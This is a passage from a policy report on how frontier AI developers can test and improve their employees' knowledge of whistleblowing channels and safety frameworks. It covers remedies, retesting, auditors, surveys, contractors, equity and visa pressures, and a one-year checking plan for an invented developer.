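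A company should set triggers for acting on employees' fear of speaking up, rather than a pass mark. For example, two frightened people in the same team could lead to more interviews, and one credible account of retaliation could lead to an investigation. With a pass mark, a manager who needed 90 per cent of his team to say they felt safe would have a reason to press them to say so.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

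More training helps after a bad result only if people failed because they didn't know something. Companies often respond with training because it is easy to arrange and document.

| Failure | Remedy | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Staff search for the channel and land on the wrong form | Add a link from that form to the channel | Watch 15 new people |
| Staff misread a clause in the policy | Rewrite the clause | Ask new readers to explain it |
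| Staff don't know that a skipped test is reportable | Retrain them with examples | Use a new scenario |
| Contractors' reports reach an unread mailbox | Repair the form and assign someone to the mailbox | Send a new test report |
| Staff think an accused executive will see the report | Change who receives such reports | Test the new route, then interview staff |
| Staff know a colleague who suffered for reporting | Investigate, and undo any retaliation | Hold confidential interviews some months later |

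The developer should repair the reporting channel before training anyone to use it. Otherwise, if the training works, staff will send more warnings to a mailbox that nobody reads. The developer can also reduce what staff need to know. For example, some staff mistake the complaints form for the anonymous channel, and changing the form is easier than correcting what 2,000 people remember. If the form let people leave out their names and forwarded safety concerns to the right team, choosing it would no longer be a dangerous mistake.

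The 11 interviewees who wouldn't report a senior executive may have different reasons that need different remedies. Suppose four thought the executive would see the report, five knew of a colleague who had lost a project after complaining, and two thought nobody would act on the report. For the first four, the developer could send reports about executives directly to the chair of the board's audit committee and explain this on the reporting form. If the chair is a close friend of the chief executive, employees might trust an outside law firm more.

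For the other seven, the developer has to show by its actions that reporting is safe and worthwhile. If it finds that a manager retaliated, it should offer the employee her project back, restore any lost pay and discipline the manager. With her agreement, it could also tell staff what it did. If the move had nothing to do with her complaint, the developer needs to explain that as far as privacy allows. The two who expect nothing to happen would need to see examples of reports that led to changes, with identifying details removed.

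Investigators need preparation too, because better-informed staff may send more tentative reports. Welch and Stubben found that second-hand reports and reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Some people send a vague first message to see whether anyone trustworthy replies. An investigator who closes such reports for lack of evidence could undo much of the training's effect.

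Each remedy should have a named owner and a deadline, whether the developer chose it or someone else required it. The board should know beforehand that successful remedies may increase the number of reports. Otherwise it might mistake an increase for failure.

### Retesting and teaching to the test

The developer can retest a repaired link or form the same day, but a retest of employees' knowledge would be more informative about six months after a course than immediately after it. Earlier research that Ho and colleagues review found that gains on security quizzes had disappeared within four to five months, and in one study within a month.

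The retest should use new questions, but some of the improvement will still come from luck. If 20 managers fail a four-option question and learn nothing, about five will pass a similar one by guessing. For people in critical roles, the checker should use a free-text scenario, which is much harder to pass by guessing.

Publishing the pass marks would let staff and outsiders hold the developer to them and make them harder to lower quietly. But it would also give managers a reason to teach the answers. A manager whose team must reach 80 per cent might message them, "If they ask about anonymity, it's the online form." The team would pass, but some of them still wouldn't know what they could report or whether the form recorded their accounts.

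The company could also meet a published target by making the test easier. In the phishing trial, a company that had promised a click rate below 5 per cent could have met that target by sending only the password email, but would have missed it with the email about holidays. Absurd wrong options would similarly make a knowledge test easier to pass. Someone outside the compliance team should therefore write or approve the questions.

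Teaching to the test does no harm when the test covers everything staff need to know. If every engineer memorises the rule to call the incident team the same day, the developer has achieved what it wanted. But teaching to the test is a problem when one question is used to check a wider understanding. An engineer who has memorised that skipped tests are reportable may not realise that a misleading public summary is reportable too.

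The developer can publish the testable statements and the pass marks but keep the questions secret. The checker can also measure how much staff have learned beyond the answers to published questions. Before any training, she writes two scenarios on the same rule, one about an agent reaching the internet and one about a stolen copy of a model's weights. She gives each scenario to a random half of her sample. Suppose 70 per cent of each half pass. The developer then releases the internet scenario as a practice question, and six months later she gives both scenarios to new random groups. If 92 per cent pass the published scenario but 72 per cent pass the secret one, staff have learned the answer to the published question but little about the rule.

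## Carrying out the checks at an AI developer

The methods described so far come mostly from hospitals, nuclear plants, government departments and ordinary large companies. No frontier AI developer appears to have published a test of what its staff know about its safety framework or whistleblowing policy, so the first to do so will have little to compare its results with.

### What is known about staff at AI companies

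In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) concluded from interviews with current and former insiders that many employees of frontier AI companies did not know, understand or trust their employers' reporting systems. The interviews can't show how common this is. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation may have had worse experiences than their colleagues, which would make the problem look more common than it is, but they may also know more about whistleblowing, which would make it look less common.

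AIWI has since developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. AIWI invites staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer a five-minute core survey and an optional ten-minute extended one. The questions cover the concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results yet.

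Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI needs a way to check that respondents work at these companies. It controls where it recruits, asks trivial questions that only an insider should know how to answer, watches for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and removes conflicting answers that suggest bad faith. These checks should keep out most pranksters, though a former employee could probably pass them.

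Removing conflicting answers could also distort the results. An employee who says she knows how to report anonymously, then names the human resources complaints form, has contradicted herself, but she is the kind of person an awareness check is meant to find. If AIWI mistook her confusion for bad faith and excluded her answers, the remaining respondents would look better informed than staff are. AIWI could guard against this by publishing the results both with and without the people it excluded.

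AIWI's privacy promises also need to be clearer. It tells respondents that there is "no metadata collection", but also that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". It may mean two different kinds of data, but a nervous employee can't tell. A developer running its own survey should list everything the software records, such as the time spent on each page.

A survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, produced a more alarming figure. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent cited fear of losing equity. But the question covered safety, capability and accuracy together, so the figure would include an engineer who didn't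 challenge an exaggerated sales claim. "AI workers" may also include many people outside frontier developers. And someone who said nothing in the meeting could have used the hotline later.

Other evidence suggests that lack of knowledge may not be the main obstacle. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. They could readily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority or support to act on them. A dozen employees at the frontier companies told The Irish Times that colleagues were discussing AI risks in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and six said that some staff were urging top executives to pause development. Neither source measured whether people knew their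 company's policy. A checker could ask interviewees where they would normally discuss a worry, without asking to see messages, and then find out whether concerns raised there ever reach anyone with a duty to respond.

### What the Future of Life Institute asks companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety and sends them a questionnaire. The questionnaire had 15 questions on whistleblowing in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and 16 in both the winter edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The winter questions are about things like whom the policy protects, which concerns it covers and how quickly the company promises to respond. None is about whether staff know any of this, and the 2026 questionnaire still concentrates on what policies contain.

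The companies' answers can help a checker write an answer key, because policies differ. In the winter edition, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy explicitly covered violations of laws and regulations, and selected none of the other options. Anthropic and Google DeepMind selected that option and also violations of the company's safety framework. An xAI engineer who thought the policy didn't cover a skipped safety test might therefore be right, although California law could still protect her for reporting it.

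Google DeepMind also answered that whistleblowers may go to regulators if the company misses its own deadlines. This promise helps only employees who remember it or can find it when a deadline passes.

The institute grades companies on their reporting culture and track record as well as the text of their policies. In 2026 it judged that Meta's reasonable policy scores were "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". Outsiders can sometimes observe this kind of company behavior, but it is hard for them to tell what staff know about the policies.

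Companies can also decline to answer. Five of the nine companies completed the 2026 questionnaire, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four that didn't. xAI had answered the winter questionnaire.

Even so, the institute could learn a lot by adding a few questions to the next edition:

- How many staff did you test on the policy in the past year, and how did you choose them?
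- How many answered, and how many passed?
- Who wrote and marked the test?
- How many test reports did you send through your reporting channel, and how many received a reply on time?

A company could still make its test too easy, so the institute should also ask for the wording of any questions the company no longer uses.

### Who could do the checking

Internal audit has the best access because it can examine the payroll, contractor register, case files and company computer systems without negotiating a contract. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to make someone, such as the head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that the company manages severe risks adequately. The Future of Life Institute compared the code with companies' 2025 safety frameworks and found no mention of internal or external audit functions in Meta's or xAI's.

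Internal auditors depend on the company for their pay, so staff may not tell them everything. The legal department is a worse choice to run the checks. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute. A legal team that checked whether staff trusted those channels would have the same conflict of interest.

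Employees may tell an outside auditor more, but the auditor can see only what the law or the contract allows. Illinois's SB 315 is due to require outside audits from 2028, and California has passed a law to create a register of AI auditors. Neither law guarantees that auditors will test what staff know. For example, if an auditor compares a developer's conduct with its safety framework, staff knowledge will matter only where the framework includes a commitment about it. A developer that wants staff awareness checked regardless should write that check into the auditor's contract.

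The state laws may not last. The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* criticises a draft federal bill that it says Anthropic had quietly circulated. By its account, the bill would stop states from requiring independent evaluations of AI companies and would override most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. If that is right and the bill passes, the Illinois audits could be scrapped before the first one takes place.

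Companies can invite reviewers without waiting for a law. Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent party assess whether a developer is following its safety framework, in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They expect such reviews to increase compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money and create security risks, since the reviewer sees confidential information. An awareness check would add little to those risks because the reviewer can learn whether an engineer would recognise a skipped test without seeing any test results.

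Anthropic already promised in its 2025 policy to have an outside review of its procedural commitments about once a year. One of those commitments was an anonymous channel for reporting non-compliance, so the reviewer could reasonably have asked 30 randomly chosen employees to find that channel.

In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those terms don't mention what staff know, though an auditor could treat a reporting channel as an internal control and test whether people can use it. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, AIWI's founder, Koch (2026), argues that OpenAI's dismissal of its safety researchers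 exposed the danger of letting companies police themselves. The dismissals, whatever the reasons for them, may well affect what staff are willing to tell an auditor the company has hired.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). The commentator Zvi later described OpenAI's evaluators as "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195*. Evaluators who talk to engineers every week could notice that nobody on a team knows which tests the safety framework requires, but the pledges, as reported, don't include checking for this. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that METR was running a longer-term pilot there to assess risks from AI research and development and from loss of control. OpenAI's description of the pilot doesn't mention staff knowledge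 either.

An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. OpenAI told the institute that outside evaluators need its approval to publish what they learn while testing a model before release. METR has said that OpenAI's review of one METR report did not change the report's conclusions, but a less established evaluator might be less willing to argue. Evaluators may also need whistleblower protection. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends extending it to outside organisations that assess critical AI risks, and to their staff.

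The EU AI Office oversees the rules for general-purpose AI. Signatories to the Code of Practice must keep records of their safety decisions for at least ten years and show them to the office on request. The code also addresses staff knowledge more clearly than the other arrangements, because it lists an anonymous staff survey as one sign of a healthy risk culture. If a company cites such a survey, the office could ask for the questions, the response rate and how the company chose staff, and check whether the company had only asked people if they felt well informed.

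Even campaigners have mostly asked for less than a test. Ganz and Koch recommend the same kinds of notice that SB 53 already requires.

| Who checks | What they can reach | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Payroll, systems and case files | Depends on the company for pay | Records, accessibility reviews and test reports |
| Outside firm hired by the board | Whatever its contract allows | May want the contract renewed | Surveys and interviews |
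| Embedded evaluators | Regular contact with technical staff | May need approval to publish | Questions about the safety framework |
| EU AI Office | Documents on request | Cannot easily sample staff | Reviewing how a company ran its survey |
| Non-profits | Public documents and volunteers | Have no list of staff | Comparing policies and published results |

### Small teams and restricted projects

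An AI developer may have only four people who run a particular biological-weapons test. The company badly needs to know whether they would recognise a breach of the framework, but any result for their team would be about four identifiable people.

A developer can keep individual scores on knowledge tests private by combining results across teams. Suppose the invented developer has 60 people in 12 safety teams. An outside firm gives everyone the same scenario, and 45 pass. The firm tells the board that 75 per cent knew what to do, and no manager sees anyone's score. The firm also sends each person the right answer privately, so the 15 who failed learn what they got wrong.

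Fear of a manager is harder to handle. If an interviewer tells the board that staff in one team fear their manager, the board can't investigate without learning which team it is. Once it acts, the manager has only four people to suspect. The board can instead make a change across all 12 teams, such as giving everyone a senior contact outside their reporting line. That may help, but the board has no reliable way to fix a problem in one very small team without exposing someone.

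Restricted projects are also harder to check, because the list of people who work on them may itself be secret. If 60 of the invented developer's 2,000 employees work on such projects, a random sample of 200 will include only about six of them. An internal auditor with access to the projects should therefore test all 60 and report only a combined result.

The most useful question for staff on restricted projects is "Whom could you tell about a danger in this project without breaking its access rules?" An engineer may know the hotline well but assume that she can't mention the project there. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its investigators can consult internal AI experts under confidentiality safeguards. A developer with a similar arrangement should name, for each restricted project, at least one person who has access to it and can receive reports about it. It should also remind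 covered employees that secrecy rules can't take away their right to make the disclosures that SB 53 protects. If the checker finds that nobody may receive reports about a project, the developer needs to fix that before it tests the staff.

### Contractors, equity and visas

SB 53 doesn't cover contractors, but a company's policy may give them more protection than the law does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all told the Future of Life Institute in the winter questionnaire that their policies protected contractors from retaliation. Google DeepMind added that contractors had fewer reporting channels than employees. A contractor who knows only the statute would underestimate his protection. Reading only the policy might lead him to try a channel he can't use.

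A developer's promise not to retaliate may not bind the agency that employs a contractor. The developer can write the promise into its contract with the agency and have internal audit review any decision to end the contractor's assignment within 90 days of a report. The 90-day period comes from a California rule that presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within that time. Ganz and Koch want other laws to copy the rule. The review works only if the developer knows who made the report. A contractor who reported anonymously would have to use his case number to reveal his identity to the investigator and ask for the review, and some won't take that risk.

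The money at stake makes employees cautious even when the law protects them. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. A long-serving employee can have much more to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). AIWI puts this at 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

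The checker can at least find out whether staff know the terms. She could ask, "Can the company cancel shares that have already vested because you reported a safety concern?" and compare the answers with the equity agreements. If half the staff say it can, the company should correct them, unless the agreements do allow it, in which case it should change the agreements.

Unvested shares are a harder problem, since an employee who loses their job normally stops earning them. The developer could promise to continue vesting while someone independent investigates a claim of retaliation, and not to exclude people who report from chances to sell their shares. Ganz and Koch want the law to name equity among the losses that a court can compensate, but a court case may take years, and an employee with a mortgage may not want to wait that long.

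A stock market listing changes employees' incentives and the correct answers to questions about their legal protections. Zvi noted Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026. Shares in a listed company are easier to sell, which may eventually make some staff feel freer to leave. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects a listed company's employees when they internally report suspected fraud against shareholders. A developer that plans to list should update its training beforehand and remeasure employees' willingness to report afterwards.

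An employee whose visa depends on her job may have to leave the country if she is dismissed. In the United States, she usually has no more than 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. Ganz and Koch warn that this can make it difficult to pursue a retaliation claim, and propose that whistleblowers receive temporary permission to stay. A developer can't grant that permission, but it can pay for an independent immigration lawyer. It can also promise to keep employing a whistleblower while it investigates an alleged reprisal, if the lawyer confirms that this preserves her status. Some employees will still be afraid to report, and training about the hotline won't change that.

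Visa status could also identify a respondent, so the checker should leave it out of the survey. It is safer to ask everyone, "What would you stand to lose if reporting went badly?" and report the answers only for the whole company.

A problem that is easier to solve is that safety researchers report faults as part of their job, so an employer might argue that a researcher who described a dangerous result wasn't blowing the whistle. Ganz and Koch note that American states don't protect such reports consistently. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report legal violations as part of their job. The invented developer could add a box to its evaluation forms saying, "I am also raising this under the whistleblowing policy." The checker can then ask researchers when they would tick it.

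### When the framework changes during the year

A knowledge test can become outdated before the checker finishes marking it. The Future of Life Institute compared five companies' frameworks, using versions dated April to September 2025. All five companies had updated or replaced their frameworks by the Institute's summer 2026 edition. The comparison had to cite version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework on who reviews its implementation, although version 3.0 was already out.

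Some policy changes reverse the correct answer to a test question. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for retreating, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from its earlier commitments to pause. An engineer who had carefully studied version 2.2 might still expect the company to pause where it no longer promised to. If the test only marked her answer wrong, the company would not learn that nobody had told her about the change.

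The checker should label each question with the framework version and clause it tests. When the framework changes, she removes the questions whose answers have changed, and marks answers that were correct under the old version as "out of date". About a month later, she can ask 50 randomly chosen staff one question about the most important change. If 20 give the old answer, the announcement of the change didn't work. Rules that staff need in an emergency, such as whom to call, should be in a short, separate document that changes as rarely as possible.

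The same 2025 comparison found that neither Google DeepMind's framework nor Meta's mentioned an internal reporting channel. An engineer at either company could have memorized the framework and still not learned from it where to report a breach. The simplest remedy is to link to the whistleblowing policy in every new version of the framework.

### When a company refuses

AIWI's founder told Transformer that an AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. AIWI had also asked the company's staff whether they supported internal channels. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The letter concerned the campaign, not the Coventry survey, but researchers who contact staff directly might reasonably expect a similar response.

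Some companies have been more welcoming. AIWI and a group of experts reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and gave its leadership detailed findings, and OpenAI has since expanded the policy. The Information reported that some companies supported AIWI's work, although the first reaction "wasn't entirely friendly". An outsider should therefore ask the company first, offer to show it the questions, and agree with it in writing on what the outsider may publish.

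If the company still refuses, there is no good substitute. An outsider can invite volunteers, as AIWI does, but can't draw a random sample without a list of staff. The outsider can still check the public copies of the policy, confirm that the published links and phone numbers work, and report volunteers' answers as individual accounts. Volunteers should use their own devices and networks, as AIWI advises.

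A regulator could do more if legislators gave it the power to require a random survey. The company would give its staff list to an independent survey firm, which would send the invitations and pass only combined results to the regulator. The company wouldn't see who answered, and the regulator wouldn't need to hold employees' names.

Companies could also publish their results voluntarily. In its 2025 framework, xAI listed an employee survey among the things it intended to publish, though the survey would cover "important future developments of AI" rather than what staff knew about its policies. Adding two questions about the reporting channel would take almost no extra work.

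### A one-year plan for the invented developer

The hypothetical developer has consent, a payroll and a budget, so it can run better checks than an outsider could. Its board's audit committee hires a survey firm that does no other work for the company. The contract lets the firm report directly to the committee and publish its own summary. Internal audit checks the records and systems. The compliance team does not write the questions or mark the answers.

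In January, internal audit and the company's lawyers agree on the testable statements, the answer key and the pass marks. The checks then run as follows.

| When | Check | Who takes part | Who sees the raw data | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Compare notices with staff lists | 2,000 employees and 300 contractors | Internal audit | Share of the 200 covered employees who acknowledged the notice |
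| February | Accessibility review | 15 employees and 10 contractors | The auditor who watches them | Faults found and repaired |
| April | Named test of procedures | All 25 people who approve releases or handle incidents | Internal audit | Number who passed first time |
| May | Anonymous knowledge test, with questions about willingness to report | All 200 covered employees, 200 of the other 1,800, and 100 contractors | Survey firm only | Response and pass rates by role |
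| June and July | Confidential interviews | 40 employees, two from each of 20 departments, and 10 contractors | The firm's interviewers only | General findings, without quotations |
| August | Trace closed safety cases | All cases if there are fewer than ten, otherwise a random ten | An internal auditor, after removal of names | How many promised remedies the company carried out |
| November | Repeat the anonymous test | Same groups, with fresh random samples where it sampled | Survey firm only | Change since May |
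| Four unannounced dates | Test reports | Four reports, one from a contractor's account | The coordinator | How many received replies on time |

The accessibility review comes first because surveying people about a form that doesn't open would be of little use. The two knowledge tests are six months apart, which leaves time to fix faults, retrain people and see whether the improvement lasts. The survey firm gives contractors their invitations directly rather than through their agencies.

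If each accessibility review session takes 30 minutes, each test 20 and each interview 45, staff will spend about 390 hours on them, or an average of around ten minutes for each of the 2,300 people who work there. The auditors and investigators will need much longer. The firm's fee will probably be more than the cost of the staff time.

The samples are large enough to find serious problems. If everyone answers and 75 per cent of the 200 other employees pass, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. For the contractors, with a pass rate of 60 per cent, it is about 8. The developer should ignore a change between May and November of less than about 8 points among the other employees, or 11 among the contractors, because chance could easily explain it.

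The survey firm deletes the link between names and answers as soon as it has sent the last reminder. Interviewers keep their notes for three months, in case the committee questions a finding, and then destroy them.

The developer may have to change the plan in response to events. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. If something similar happened at the invented developer in August, it should put the questions about willingness to a new random sample within a few weeks rather than wait until November.

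A smaller developer with, say, 80 employees could test everyone in an afternoon, but few groups would be large enough to report on separately. It should instead publish one company-wide figure and rely more on an outside interviewer.

The invented developer publishes its results the following January, including any pass marks it missed. It waits to describe a fault in the reporting channel until it has repaired it, but no longer than that. Its entry on the anonymous channel might read:

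> In May, our survey firm invited 200 randomly chosen employees who are not covered employees under SB 53. Of these, 164 answered and 121 identified the anonymous reporting form. That is 74 per cent of those who answered and 61 per cent of those invited. We missed our pass mark of 80 per cent. The most common mistake was to choose the human resources complaints form, which asks for a name. In August we added a link from that form to the anonymous one.
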